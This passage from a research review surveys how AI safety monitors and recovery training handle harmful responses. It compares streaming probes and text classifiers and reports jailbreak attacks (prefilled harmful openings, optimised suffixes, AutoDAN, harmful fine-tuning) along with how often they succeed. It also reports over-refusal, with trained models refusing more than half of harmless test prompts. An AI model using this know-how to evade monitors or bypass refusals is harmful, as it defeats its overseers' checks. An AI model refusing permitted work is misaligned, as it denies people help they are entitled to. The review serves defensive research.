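In Hu and colleagues' data, 68% of prompts were harmful, and about 13% of harmful prompts and 8% of safe ones led to harmful responses. If only 1% of prompts were harmful and both rates stayed the same, 98% of harmful responses would follow safe prompts, instead of 23%, and a check of the prompt alone would miss them.

The two rates would not both stay the same, because even the safe prompts in that set were more likely to lead to harmful content than a question about cooking. But the calculation shows how much depends on $r_p$ in ordinary traffic. Suppose that 1% of prompts are harmful and 5% of those get an unsafe response. The missed-prompt share is then about 17% if one safe prompt in 10,000 also gets an unsafe response, and about 66% if one in 1,000 does. Telling these two rates apart would take tens of thousands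 of safe prompts.

Using human labels in place of a real check also leaves out the harmful prompts that a real check would pass by mistake. Doda's last-token probes, for example, passed 13% to 36% of the requests wrapped in jailbreak templates. Unsafe responses to such prompts belong in the missed-prompt share, but a better check could catch those prompts. Even a perfect check for harmful requests could not prevent unsafe responses to truly harmless prompts.

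None of these figures is an estimate for ordinary use, because researchers wrote or selected most of the prompts. A study of ordinary use would start with a random sample of conversations from a working assistant. The model would have to answer even the prompts that the prompt check flagged, at least offline. If the assistant blocked those prompts, every unsafe response would come from a prompt that had passed the check, so the missed-prompt share would be 100% however good the check was.

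Estimating the share of unsafe responses in which the harm arises after the prompt has been read, to within five percentage points, takes about 400 unsafe responses. If one response in 10,000 is unsafe, finding that many would take about four million conversations, far too many for people to read. A classifier could pick out the suspicious ones, and people could then label those and a random sample of the rest.

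The random sample takes the most reading. If people read 20,000 of the remaining responses and found nothing unsafe, the true rate among the remainder could still be as high as 0.015%, which is more than the assumed rate for all traffic. To be fairly sure that the classifier had missed no more than about a tenth of the unsafe responses, they would have to read around 300,000. The study could use a smaller random sample if it ran several different classifiers and people read more of the responses that any of them rated slightly suspicious.

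The same data could supply the other two shares. Annotators could mark the first unsafe sentence in each of the 400 responses and keep the cases they disagree on as a separate group. The researchers could also generate 100 new responses to each of the 400 prompts. If a prompt leads to an unsafe response 0.9% of the time, about one of its new responses would be unsafe on average. If it does so 90% of the time, about 90 would be unsafe, and a good prompt probe could have predicted the original failure.

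Those 400 prompts would show how many unsafe responses were due to chance. They would overstate the share of mixed prompts in all traffic, because a prompt that often leads to unsafe responses is more likely to enter the sample. To measure that share, the researchers would have to rerun prompts drawn at random from all traffic.

Outsiders could run parts of such a study on public chat logs with an open-weight model. Only the company that runs a commercial assistant has its conversations and the model's internal activations, but the company could publish the counts without releasing any user's text.

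## Reading the model's state while it writes

In the worked example, the best forecast of harm from the prompt alone is 0.9%. One token later, the forecast is zero if the response has opened with a refusal and 90% if it hasn't. That token accounts for about 90% of the variance in the outcome, so a monitor that keeps reading while the model writes can use information that isn't available from the prompt. It is less clear whether existing monitors use that information or mostly detect again that the request was harmful.

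### From scores to a decision

A response monitor scores each token as the model writes it, combines the scores so far by a fixed rule, and stops the response if the result passes a threshold. A response probe computes its scores from activations the model has already produced, so it adds very little computation. A text monitor is a separate model that reads the text. It works with any assistant, but it has to process every token itself.

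The rule for combining scores matters because a long response gives the monitor hundreds of chances to be wrong. If each token of a harmless response had an independent 0.01% chance of raising a false alarm, and one alarm were enough, the monitor would stop 4.9% of harmless 500-token responses. Designers have tried several ways to reduce this:

- Qwen3Guard-Stream, the text monitor described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, requires two unsafe tokens in a row.
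- The monitor from *From Judgment to Interference* counts unsafe tokens anywhere in the response and stops at the $k$-th.
- Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system at Anthropic that uses a running average of recent scores, so a single odd token has little effect.

A stricter rule raises fewer false alarms but misses more harmful responses. As $k$ increased in *From Judgment to Interference*, the share of stopped responses that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful responses that the monitor stopped fell from about 99% to 91%. Since about 44% of the responses in that dataset are harmful, the monitor must have stopped about 15% of harmless responses at the most sensitive setting and 1.5% at the strictest. Even a 1.5% rate would produce many false alarms in ordinary use. If one response in 1,000 were harmful, about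 94% of the responses stopped at that setting would be harmless.

A classifier trained on complete responses does much worse when judging unfinished ones. In the same study, one such classifier with 7 billion parameters wrongly flagged 7% of harmless responses when it read them whole, but 37% when it judged them again after every token. A monitor of the same size, trained on labels for individual tokens, wrongly flagged about 2%.

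### Labels for responses, decisions for tokens

Most safety datasets have one label per response, but a streaming monitor has to decide at every token. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two responses that share a harmless beginning, after which only one becomes harmful. If training applies each response's label to all its tokens, the shared beginning counts as harmful once and harmless once. In general, if a share $r$ of the responses with a given beginning are harmful, the average loss for a score $s$ on that beginning is

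$$-r\log s-(1-r)\log(1-s)$$

which is lowest at $s=r$. Here $r$ is 0.5, so training pushes the score towards 0.5 on text that contains no harm.

This is a fault only if the score is meant to show whether harm has already appeared. If it is meant to forecast whether harm will follow, 0.5 is correct. Monitors are built for both purposes, so an alarm that would be a mistake in detecting harm can be a success in forecasting it.

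**Sampling continuations.** The Qwen Team turned response labels into token labels by testing how each beginning tends to continue:

1. Take an unsafe response and cut it off after token $i$.
2. Have several language models write continuations from that point.
3. Have a safety classifier judge each completed response. If at least 85% are unsafe or controversial, the beginning passes the first test.
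4. Have a large language model judge the beginning alone, without guessing what comes next.
5. Mark the first token at which both tests find the text unsafe. That token and all later ones get the response's label.

The fourth step is necessary because a harmless beginning can still nearly always lead to harm, as "Sure, here is" might after a dangerous request. The team chose the 85% threshold because it agreed well with human labels.

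Kavumba and colleagues use the same kind of sampling to train StreamGuard, a monitor that predicts the average harmfulness of 16 continuations, four from each of four models. Training it doesn't require a second judge or a label marking exactly where the harm begins. But the forecast is based on what those four models would write, and the assistant being monitored might refuse more or less often than they do. Sixteen samples also give only a rough estimate. If half of all continuations are harmful, the standard error is about 0.125, even if every sample is independent.

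**Weighting the tokens.** Sampling and judging continuations for every beginning is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues instead keep the response label and change how much each token counts. Let $\bar z_t$ be the probe's raw score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, $y$ the response's label and $\ell$ the usual loss for one prediction. The loss for the response is

$$L=\sum_t w_t\,\ell(y,\bar z_t),\qquad w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_s\exp(\bar z_s/\tau)}$$

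where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores.

Suppose a harmful response has 100 harmless tokens with a score of −4, followed by 20 harmful ones with a score of 2. With $\tau=1$, the harmless tokens together get 1.2% of the weight, compared with 83% if every token counted equally, so their low scores are barely penalized. In a harmless response, the weight goes to the highest-scoring tokens, which are the most likely false alarms, and training pushes their scores down.

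The token weights depend on the probe's own scores, which mean little at the start of training. The *SingProbe Technical Report* warns that a few tokens with high scores by chance could dominate early on. SingProbe, the report's response probe, weights all tokens equally until its predictions have spread out, then shifts weight towards the high-scoring ones.

Both versions of the loss reward high scores on any tokens that separate harmful responses from harmless ones, so the high scores need not begin at the onset. If a keyword or the model's agreement to a dangerous request reliably separates the two, the score can rise there, before any harm.

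### Finding the response and finding the place

The SingProbe team compared four training methods using the same data, base model and probe design. They measured the area under the ROC curve twice, first ranking whole responses by their highest token score and then ranking individual tokens. The averages over three test sets were:

| Training method | Ranking responses | Ranking tokens |
|---|---|---|
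| All tokens weighted equally | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| Kelp | 0.991 | 0.919 |
| SingProbe | 0.989 | 0.948 |

Kelp's method was the best at ranking responses but the worst at ranking tokens, so a monitor can be excellent at recognising harmful responses without being especially good at finding where the harm is. Weighting the tokens clearly helped with finding the harm, but SingProbe's refinement barely improved on the method of Cunningham and colleagues.

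Even the token ranking partly measures how well a monitor separates safe responses from unsafe ones, because many of the safe tokens come from responses that are safe throughout. Suppose a fifth of the safe tokens come from unsafe responses. A monitor that gave every token of an unsafe response the same high score, and every other token the same low score, would reach 0.9 without locating the unsafe tokens within any response.

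### During decoding or afterwards

A monitor that waits for the complete response has more text to judge, but it may read the model's state after the clearest signal has passed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this problem in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*. They added "Note that this is" to a response and measured how readily the model would continue with "illegal and unethical". On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the results for harmful and harmless responses overlapped when the test came at the end, but much less when the researchers tested throughout decoding and kept the strongest result. The signal was clearest just after harmful content appeared, and then weakened.

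Their full system ran the test at a random 20% of decoding steps, using a copy of the model fine-tuned for it. It stopped an average of 95.1% of harmful prompts across seven attacks, compared with 80.1% for a method that has the model assess its own finished response. The fine-tuning may explain part of that gap. The test also uses token probabilities instead of activations, so it doesn't show when during generation a response probe would work best.

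Trained text monitors, by contrast, do better when they read the complete response. Qwen3Guard-Stream's average F1 score on English responses was two to three points below that of the version that reads complete responses. That loss is small compared with the benefit of being able to stop a response early.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared probes and text monitors on responses that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had written itself. Their probes read the activations of one layer and differed in how they combined the tokens:

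| Monitor | Area under the curve, complete response | Harmful responses caught while streaming | Median position of first alarm | Harmless responses stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor, 7B | 0.995 | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| Probe, rolling | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Probe, mean of all tokens | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29.1% | 8.1% |
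| Probe, last token only | 0.972 | 61.8% | 25.7% | 14.5% |

The position is a share of the response's length, measured only where the monitor raised an alarm.

The two text monitors performed almost equally on complete responses, but one of them missed more than two-fifths of the harmful responses during streaming. A test on finished text is therefore a poor guide to how a monitor will perform during decoding. The rolling probe caught slightly fewer harmful responses than Qwen3Guard-Stream and stopped far fewer harmless ones, while Qwen3Guard-Stream needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation. Because their false alarm rates differ, the table doesn't show which is more accurate, but it does show that a probe requiring little computation can be competitive.

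Guan and colleagues also tested whether a probe could restore protection lost in fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning had raised the success rate of attacks on a 14-billion-parameter model to 50%. Replacing every response that the rolling probe flagged with a refusal cut the rate to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. In this test, the researchers ran complete responses through the 32-billion-parameter model, and the probe then scored them.

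### The end of the prompt against the response

Few studies compare the prompt state and the response state on the same data. SafeSwitch provides one comparison, since it predicted unsafe responses better once its compliance classifier could read three response tokens. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, followed the state for longer. They recorded activations from thousands of harmless and malicious instructions and modelled each group as a cloud of points. For the state $h_t$ at each token, they then calculated

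$$r_t=d_{\text{benign}}(h_t)-d_{\text{malicious}}(h_t)$$

where each $d$ is the distance to the centre of a cloud, adjusted for the cloud's spread. A rising $r_t$ means that the state is moving towards the malicious instructions.

At the end of the prompt, the model's internal states for successful jailbreaks often overlapped with those for harmless requests. During decoding, the jailbreak states moved towards those for malicious requests. This happened almost immediately in Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. Liu and colleagues conclude that the response reveals an intention that the prompt had disguised.

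The prompt may have contained more evidence than this measure could detect, since Doda's whole-message method caught most of the jailbreaks that last-token probes had missed. The comparison also included no jailbreaks that the model refused, so we can't tell whether the state moved because the response was harmful or because any discussion of the request, including a refusal, would move it that way.

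TrajGuard smooths $r_t$ over eight tokens and eight layers and raises an alarm when the result stays above the threshold for three steps. The assistant model then judges the text so far, and TrajGuard stops the response only if the judgment is "unsafe". Across twelve attacks, this reduced the average attack success rate from 52% to 2% on Llama-2-7B and from 75% to 10% on Mistral-7B. For most attacks, it intervened after 18 to 33 tokens. Without the assistant model's judgment, false positives rose by 18.4 percentage points instead of 1.0, so the movement of the activations alone was too unreliable to justify stopping a response. All twelve attacks work through the prompt, so these results don't show how well the method would work when the opening of the response is supplied.

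**Several continuations of one beginning.** The clearest way to show that a response monitor does better than a prompt probe is to hold the prompt fixed, and one SingProbe experiment comes close. The team chose 16 prompts, each with a safe beginning of a response for which three to five of eight continuations were unsafe. From each beginning, the model wrote 24 different 64-token passages. SingProbe scored the end of each passage, and the model then completed the response eight times from that point.

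When the team discarded the highest-scoring half of the passages, the share of unsafe completions fell from about 76% to 53%. Choosing which passages to discard with full knowledge of the results would not have lowered it further. A probe that read only the prompt would have done no better than chance at choosing between passages that followed the same prompt, so SingProbe probably used information from the response.

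The experiment doesn't show that SingProbe predicted the harm before it appeared, because some passages may already have contained it. The 76% is also puzzling, because the team had picked beginnings that led to harm about half the time. Perhaps requiring 24 different passages gave unusual continuations too much weight. If the team ranked the passages from all 16 prompts together, differences between prompts could also explain some of the improvement.

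In another experiment, the team recorded SingProbe's score at the end of 500 safe beginnings. The share of unsafe continuations rose from about 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 43% in the highest. The scores did predict unsafe continuations, but the beginnings followed different prompts, 350 from unsafe examples and 150 from safe ones. A probe that only recognised dangerous requests might have produced much of the same pattern.

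### Monitors on live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues report results from real use of a system that looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. If the probe's score is suspicious, the exchange goes to a second classifier, built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted sum of the two classifiers' scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

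From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on live traffic as a shadow deployment, meaning its verdicts didn't affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, so the second classifier cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it received. With this second check, the probe can be far more sensitive than it could be if every exchange it flagged were cut off.

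The system flagged one exchange in 2,000, so false alarms affected at most that share. The flag rate doesn't measure how much harm the system missed. To assess that, Anthropic relied on people who tried to break the system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

An earlier comparison tested whether it helps to read the response together with the prompt. Testers found 13 serious attacks in 695,000 attempts when separate classifiers checked the prompt and the response, and two in 226,000 when one classifier read both together. The second rate is less than half the first, but with so few attacks the difference could easily be due to chance. At the first rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four serious attacks on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

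When testing on stored attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the classifier raised an alarm at any point in the response. They note that this may underestimate the attack success rate. If the alarm came near the end, a user watching the text appear could already have read most of the answer.

Like other classifiers, response monitors may be less reliable against people who deliberately try to evade them.

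### Alarms before the onset

A monitor that raises an early alarm may be reacting to the request or to a single word, and the most widely used timing test can't rule this out. In about 86% of the Qwen Team's 813 unsafe responses, Qwen3Guard-Stream's first alarm fell within the sentence that people had marked. But that sentence was the first one in 91% of the responses, so stopping every response at its first token would score higher than the monitor.

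Kavumba and colleagues count any alarm raised before that sentence ends as on time. By this measure, StreamGuard was on time in 92.6% of cases and never raised an alarm in 4.9%, compared with 89.9% and 7.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. A monitor that stopped every response at the first token would always be on time, so these figures are informative only alongside the rates of false alarms on harmless responses, which were nearly equal for the two monitors, at 4.5% and 4.6%.

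On the 300 responses with hand-marked tokens in *NExT-Guard*, both Qwen3Guard-Stream and the monitor from *From Judgment to Interference* tended to raise the alarm before the first unsafe token. *NExT-Guard* attributes this to overfitting on keywords, but monitors that correctly predicted harm would produce the same pattern, since all of these responses did become unsafe. Separating the two explanations would require continuing each beginning that set off an early alarm many times and counting how often harm followed.

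NExT-Guard's own alarms matched the marked onsets more closely. It breaks the activations of an existing safety classifier into many separate features and tracks the 32 that best distinguish unsafe examples from safe ones, so it needs no token labels. Its average F1 score on responses was 7.3 points higher than the best rival streaming monitor's, but nearly all of that lead came from one of three test sets.

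SingProbe raised few false alarms on ordinary mathematics, programming and general questions, flagging only about 0.01% of its larger base model's responses. TrajGuard's first stage triggered a second judgment 0.06 times per request on ordinary instructions, but 0.47 times on harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so at least part of its signal must come from the subject matter.

The training data may encourage this. The SingProbe team's synthetic data pairs unsafe prompts with both harmful responses and refusals, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising a harmful request. But it pairs harmless prompts only with harmless responses, as does the data that Kavumba and colleagues used. A monitor could do well on such data by learning to label a response unsafe whenever the request is harmful and the model complies, which is the rule built into SafeSwitch.

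That rule would be useful after a supplied or unlucky opening. A monitor that checks for both a dangerous prompt and a compliant response can stop harmful responses without stopping refusals. But the rule would fail, as a prompt probe does, when a harmless request leads to a harmful response. A monitor may well learn more than this rule, since harmful text has features of its own, but pooled test scores can't show that it has.

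A better test would use only prompts that have led to both safe and unsafe responses, and compare scores between responses to the same prompt. A probe that reads only the prompt would give those responses the same score, so its area under the curve would be exactly 0.5. Plotting a response monitor's area under the curve at each token, separately for harmful and harmless prompts, would show how much the response improves the monitor's predictions and whether they improve before the harm appears.

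## Training models to stop after a harmful start

An external monitor stops a harmful response, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch the monitor off. The alternative is to train the model to stop by itself. Ordinary safety training contains almost no examples of this, so researchers have started to write the beginning of a harmful response and train the model to refuse from there.

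### Refusing from the middle of a harmful answer

Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Half the time, the model sees only the request and learns to refuse as usual. The rest of the time, it also sees the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, with $k$ drawn at random from 1 to 100, and learns to write the refusal from that point. The training minimises

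$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

where $x'$ is a harmless instruction and $y'$ the original model's answer to it. The second term keeps the model useful, and $\alpha$ was 0.2. The first term counts only the tokens of the refusal, so the model never learns to write the harmful part.

Applied to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already had safety training, the method changed the attack success rates as follows, in percent:

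| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 20 harmful tokens supplied | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The cost in usefulness was small. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, Llama-2's win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

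An optimised suffix is a string found by computer search and added to the request to make a compliant opening more likely. Recovery training helped less against these suffixes than against prefilling. This may be because a suffix changes the prompt, so it could also weaken the model's internal signs that the request is harmful, which a supplied opening can't do.

Since half of the examples were ordinary refusals, some of the benefit could have come from extra safety training of any kind. Lyu and colleagues later ran a control for this, training Llama-2 on the same safety data with and without a 50-token harmful start before each refusal. When they then began the model's responses with 25 harmful tokens, the attack succeeded on 75.3% of requests after training on ordinary refusals and on 3.8% after training on refusals that followed a harmful start. This is good evidence that a lack of these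 recovery examples is one cause of the failures. The sampling attack has no similar control, and additional ordinary refusals could explain much of the gain there by making the model more likely to open with a refusal.

### How far the training reaches

The protection weakens as the harmful start gets longer. In the same experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, recovery training with 50-token starts held the attack success rate to 4.2% when the attack also used a 50-token start. The rate rose to 20.6% at 75 tokens and 29.0% at 100.

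*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer starts. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, gave the beginning of each to other models, and looked for a refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, an ordinary Gemma-2-9B chat model refused at most 1.3% of requests, while a version with recovery training refused between 47% and 61%, depending on the test set. The training therefore carried over only partly to starts five times as long as the 100-token maximum in Qi and colleagues' recipe.

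Counting stock refusal phrases misses cases where a model stops without using one or takes more than 50 tokens to stop. But the drop in refusals is too large for these missed cases to be the main explanation. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025 that resisted short harmful openings well, refused fewer than 25% of AdvBench requests after 100 harmful tokens.

Zhang and colleagues describe an arms race in which attackers respond to deeper training by supplying longer openings. Training on longer starts would presumably help, but each added harmful token is also further evidence that the text is a harmful answer, and language models learn to continue text in the way it began.

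Two other results suggest that training a model to recover gives limited protection. AutoDAN, an automated method for rewriting requests, succeeded against the recovery-trained Gemma 94% of the time, compared with 92% against the original. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions also removed most of the protection. After 50 training steps, the refusal rate following a 100-token harmful start fell from about 90% to 10%.

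### A second start for the same response

Any-Depth Alignment itself involves no further training of the model. Zhang and colleagues take the assistant header, the marker tokens that open the model's turn, and insert it again in the middle of a response. In one version, the software does the following at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens:

1. It makes a temporary copy of the response so far and adds the assistant header.
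2. It lets the model write up to 20 tokens from there.
3. If those tokens contain a refusal, it ends the response with that refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original.

After 500 harmful tokens, this raised the ordinary Gemma model's refusal rate from nearly zero to between 79% and 94%, and Claude Sonnet 4's to above 95%.

The weights and the harmful text are the same with and without the header, so the model must already have been able to recognise the harm and refuse, but it didn't do so in the middle of a turn. I think this is the clearest evidence that ordinary safety training ties refusal to the start of a turn. The header may also help by making the harmful text look like a finished message that the model no longer has to continue. Asking the model whether its response was harmful worked slightly better on Gemma, with detection rates of 95% to 99%, but raised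 false alarms on 20.6% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

In the other version of the method, a linear probe reads the model's state at the inserted header, and the software stops the response if the probe flags it. The paper's best-known result, a refusal rate near 100% after as many as 2,500 harmful tokens, comes from this version. Each "refusal" in that result is a flag from the probe, so this version is an external monitor.

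The probe is weaker evidence about the model than the restored refusals are, because it reads the state after hundreds of harmful tokens, when any model that follows the text well should represent what the text is about. Still, the probe adds to the evidence that a model can recognise harm without refusing. On a distilled DeepSeek model, the inserted header restored refusals less reliably, yet the probe still flagged nearly everything. After Gemma had 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the probe also flagged over 99% of 100-token harmful starts. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which presents a defence against harmful fine-tuning, draws the same distinction between losing safe behaviour and losing information about harm.

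Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest that the model's safety assessment is "locked" during ordinary decoding, because its states at the latest response token didn't separate harmful from harmless text well. Part of their evidence is a plot that reduces thousands of dimensions to two, which can hide a real separation. Probes on ordinary response tokens work well in other studies, so the information seems to be present at those tokens too, though easier to read at the header.

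Bach and colleagues also recovered refusals without retraining, by amplifying the changes that alignment training had made. At each step, they lowered the score of every token that the base model scored higher than the aligned model did, in proportion to the gap. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the attack success rate after a four-token harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most general test scores moved by only one or two points.

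This method can only strengthen differences that safety training has already made. Some tendency to refuse must therefore have remained after the harmful opening, but it was too weak to change the outcome. The test supplied only four tokens, however, so it provides little evidence about whether any of that tendency remains after 500.

### Harmful text inside a refusal

Qi and colleagues' examples always put the harmful text at the start of the response. Lyu and colleagues instead cut a refusal at a random point, added the first tokens of a harmful answer, and let the model continue. They then designed a training method for this situation:

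1. Take a refusal and insert the same 50 harmful tokens at each of 32 random positions, which gives 32 partial responses.
2. For each one, calculate $\Phi=H-R$. Here $H$ is the average log-probability of the next tokens of the harmful answer, and $R$ is that of the likeliest of four short refusals.
3. Train the model to write the refusal from the partial response with the highest $\Phi$, where it leans most towards continuing the harm.

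The attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat, in percent, were:

| Training | 25 harmful tokens inside a refusal | 100 inside a refusal | 25 at the start | 100 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6 | 85.8 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| Recovery from harmful starts | 18.4 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 20.9 |
| Recovery from the worst position | 2.7 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 21.2 |

With ordinary training, the refusal before the harmful text gave no protection. The model therefore tends to continue harmful text even when that text comes after the start of a response, and making the opening safer can't remove this tendency.

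In the second row, the model trained on harmful starts did worse when there was a partly written refusal, even though that should make it easier to return to refusing. The model seems to have learned partly to recover from one particular arrangement of text. The model trained on inserted passages showed the opposite pattern with 100 harmful tokens, failing on 5.9% of requests when the tokens followed part of a refusal and on 21.2% when they came first. Recovery therefore depends on the surrounding text as well as the amount of harmful text, and training affects how the model uses the surrounding text.

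Training on the worst position had mixed effects on recovery from harmful starts compared with the simpler method. It made little difference on Llama-2. On Llama-3.1-8B it helped with longer starts, cutting the attack success rate from 20.6% to 10.9% after 75 supplied tokens and from 29.0% to 23.1% after 100. On Gemma-2-9B it made recovery somewhat worse, raising the rate after 25 tokens from 7.1% to 13.8%. The comparison changes both the range of positions and the choice of the worst one, so we can't tell which change helped. Lyu and colleagues present the method as a first step.

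Both kinds of recovery training start from a harmful request, so there is little reason to expect them to stop a response that drifts into harm after a harmless question. To train for this case, a developer would need examples with a harmless request, a long safe stretch and then a harmful passage. The right continuation would often be to return to the safe answer instead of refusing.

### Recovering from a bad chain of thought

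Reasoning models need to recover earlier, before the answer begins. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five distilled DeepSeek models and gave them to the other four. The average share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 58% to 37%. Reasoning from the safest model raised the share for the other four from 44% to 64%.

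The training method RECAP uses reinforcement learning and starts some of the model's responses with misleading reasoning, which leads towards complying with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. The model writes the rest. The reward depends only on its final answer, and the supplied tokens don't enter the loss, so the model can earn a high reward only by departing from the supplied reasoning.

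Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with the same reinforcement learning without the supplied reasoning. Averaged over two models, RECAP improved safety by 12.3% on direct harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks, and it improved helpfulness by 7.8% on harmless requests that models tend to refuse. It did not reduce performance in mathematics. Models trained with RECAP also stayed safer when an attacker repeatedly reset their reasoning.

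These results fit Young's account of shallow alignment, since the supplied reasoning exposes the model to bad starts that rarely occur in its own responses. Including both kinds of bad start also matters, because a model trained only on harmful requests with bad reasoning could learn to refuse whenever the reasoning looks unusual.

The model could learn another shortcut, though, reversing whatever came first, because all the supplied reasoning was wrong. The training data included prompts without supplied reasoning, which should discourage this, and the improvement on ordinary prompts suggests that the model learned something more useful.

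### An early decision that is harder to overturn

Ma and colleagues keep the decision to comply or refuse near the start of the response. Their ShallowDefend models write an assessment, then a label stating the decision, then the reply. Three further experiments test this approach against the failures that recovery training targets.

In the first test, the researchers forced the label to "comply" on harmful requests. Models that followed the format without this training then gave mostly harmful replies. The trained models remained much safer, and one Llama version was about as safe as when it chose its own label. Training had therefore changed the replies as well as the labels, even though the reward for that version did not depend on what the reply said.

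Next, they forced the label to "refuse" and supplied the first tokens of a harmful reply after it. A few tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model lost its safety much more slowly as the supplied text grew, but the trained Qwen3-8B did only slightly better than its untrained version. An explicit decision can thus produce some recovery as a side effect, but not reliably. Ma and colleagues accept this limit because their defence assumes that an attacker controls only the user's messages.

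The last experiment varied the sampling settings, with 1,248 samples for each model. When the untrained Llama model switched its label to "comply", about two-thirds of the replies were harmful. The trained models switched to "comply" at most 0.2% of the time. In the worked example, this training would mainly make the bad opening rarer, while recovery training would make it less damaging. A developer could combine them, since they reduce different factors that are multiplied together.

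The training also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On XSB, a test made of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, Llama trained with the label reward refused 54.4% of prompts, up from 30.0%, and Qwen refused 56.8%, up from 15.6%. The paper calls the loss of helpfulness modest, which is hard to reconcile with refusing more than half of these prompts. The trained Llama model also remained vulnerable to human-written attacks. Only 58.5% of its replies to them were safe, compared with 38.0% before training.

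### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a change OpenAI made for GPT-5 in what safety training rewards. Earlier models learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, so they could treat requests for the same information differently depending on the wording. When asked in two ways for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks material, OpenAI's o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one with more suspicious wording.

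Under the new method, the model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores the final response with

$$r=h\cdot s$$

where $s$ measures how well the response keeps to the safety policy and $h$ how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. Offering a safe alternative counts as helpful. A seriously unsafe response earns nothing however useful it is, and a bare refusal earns little.

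The researchers used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. The new method made responses safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and left safety about the same on clearly benign or malicious ones. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

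The remaining failures were also less serious. Among unsafe responses to prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, although the two models differ in many other ways.

Multiplying helpfulness by safety to compute the reward may explain part of this pattern. Suppose a fully safe response scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while one with a slight violation scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety. The second gets the higher reward, 0.63 compared with 0.6. Such a reward strongly discourages serious harm but can permit small lapses. That would fit the slight loss of safety that Yuan and colleagues found on malicious requests about illegal activity, where they think the additional failures were mostly mild.

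Scoring the whole output could also make alignment less shallow. The first words of a limited answer don't determine how harmful it will be, because any later sentence can add too much detail. Young's analysis implies that later tokens should therefore receive more training signal. This is only a prediction, because the paper doesn't measure how the model's probabilities changed at each position. It also doesn't test recovery from a supplied harmful opening, which would still be rare in training.

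Output-based training also makes the model's behaviour late in a response matter more, because a limited answer must stay within the policy for several paragraphs and so has more chances to go wrong than a short refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes output-centred safety as a growing line of research but takes a more cautious approach. It leaves unchanged which requests the model refuses and adjusts the model's activations so that refusals include an explanation and safer alternatives.
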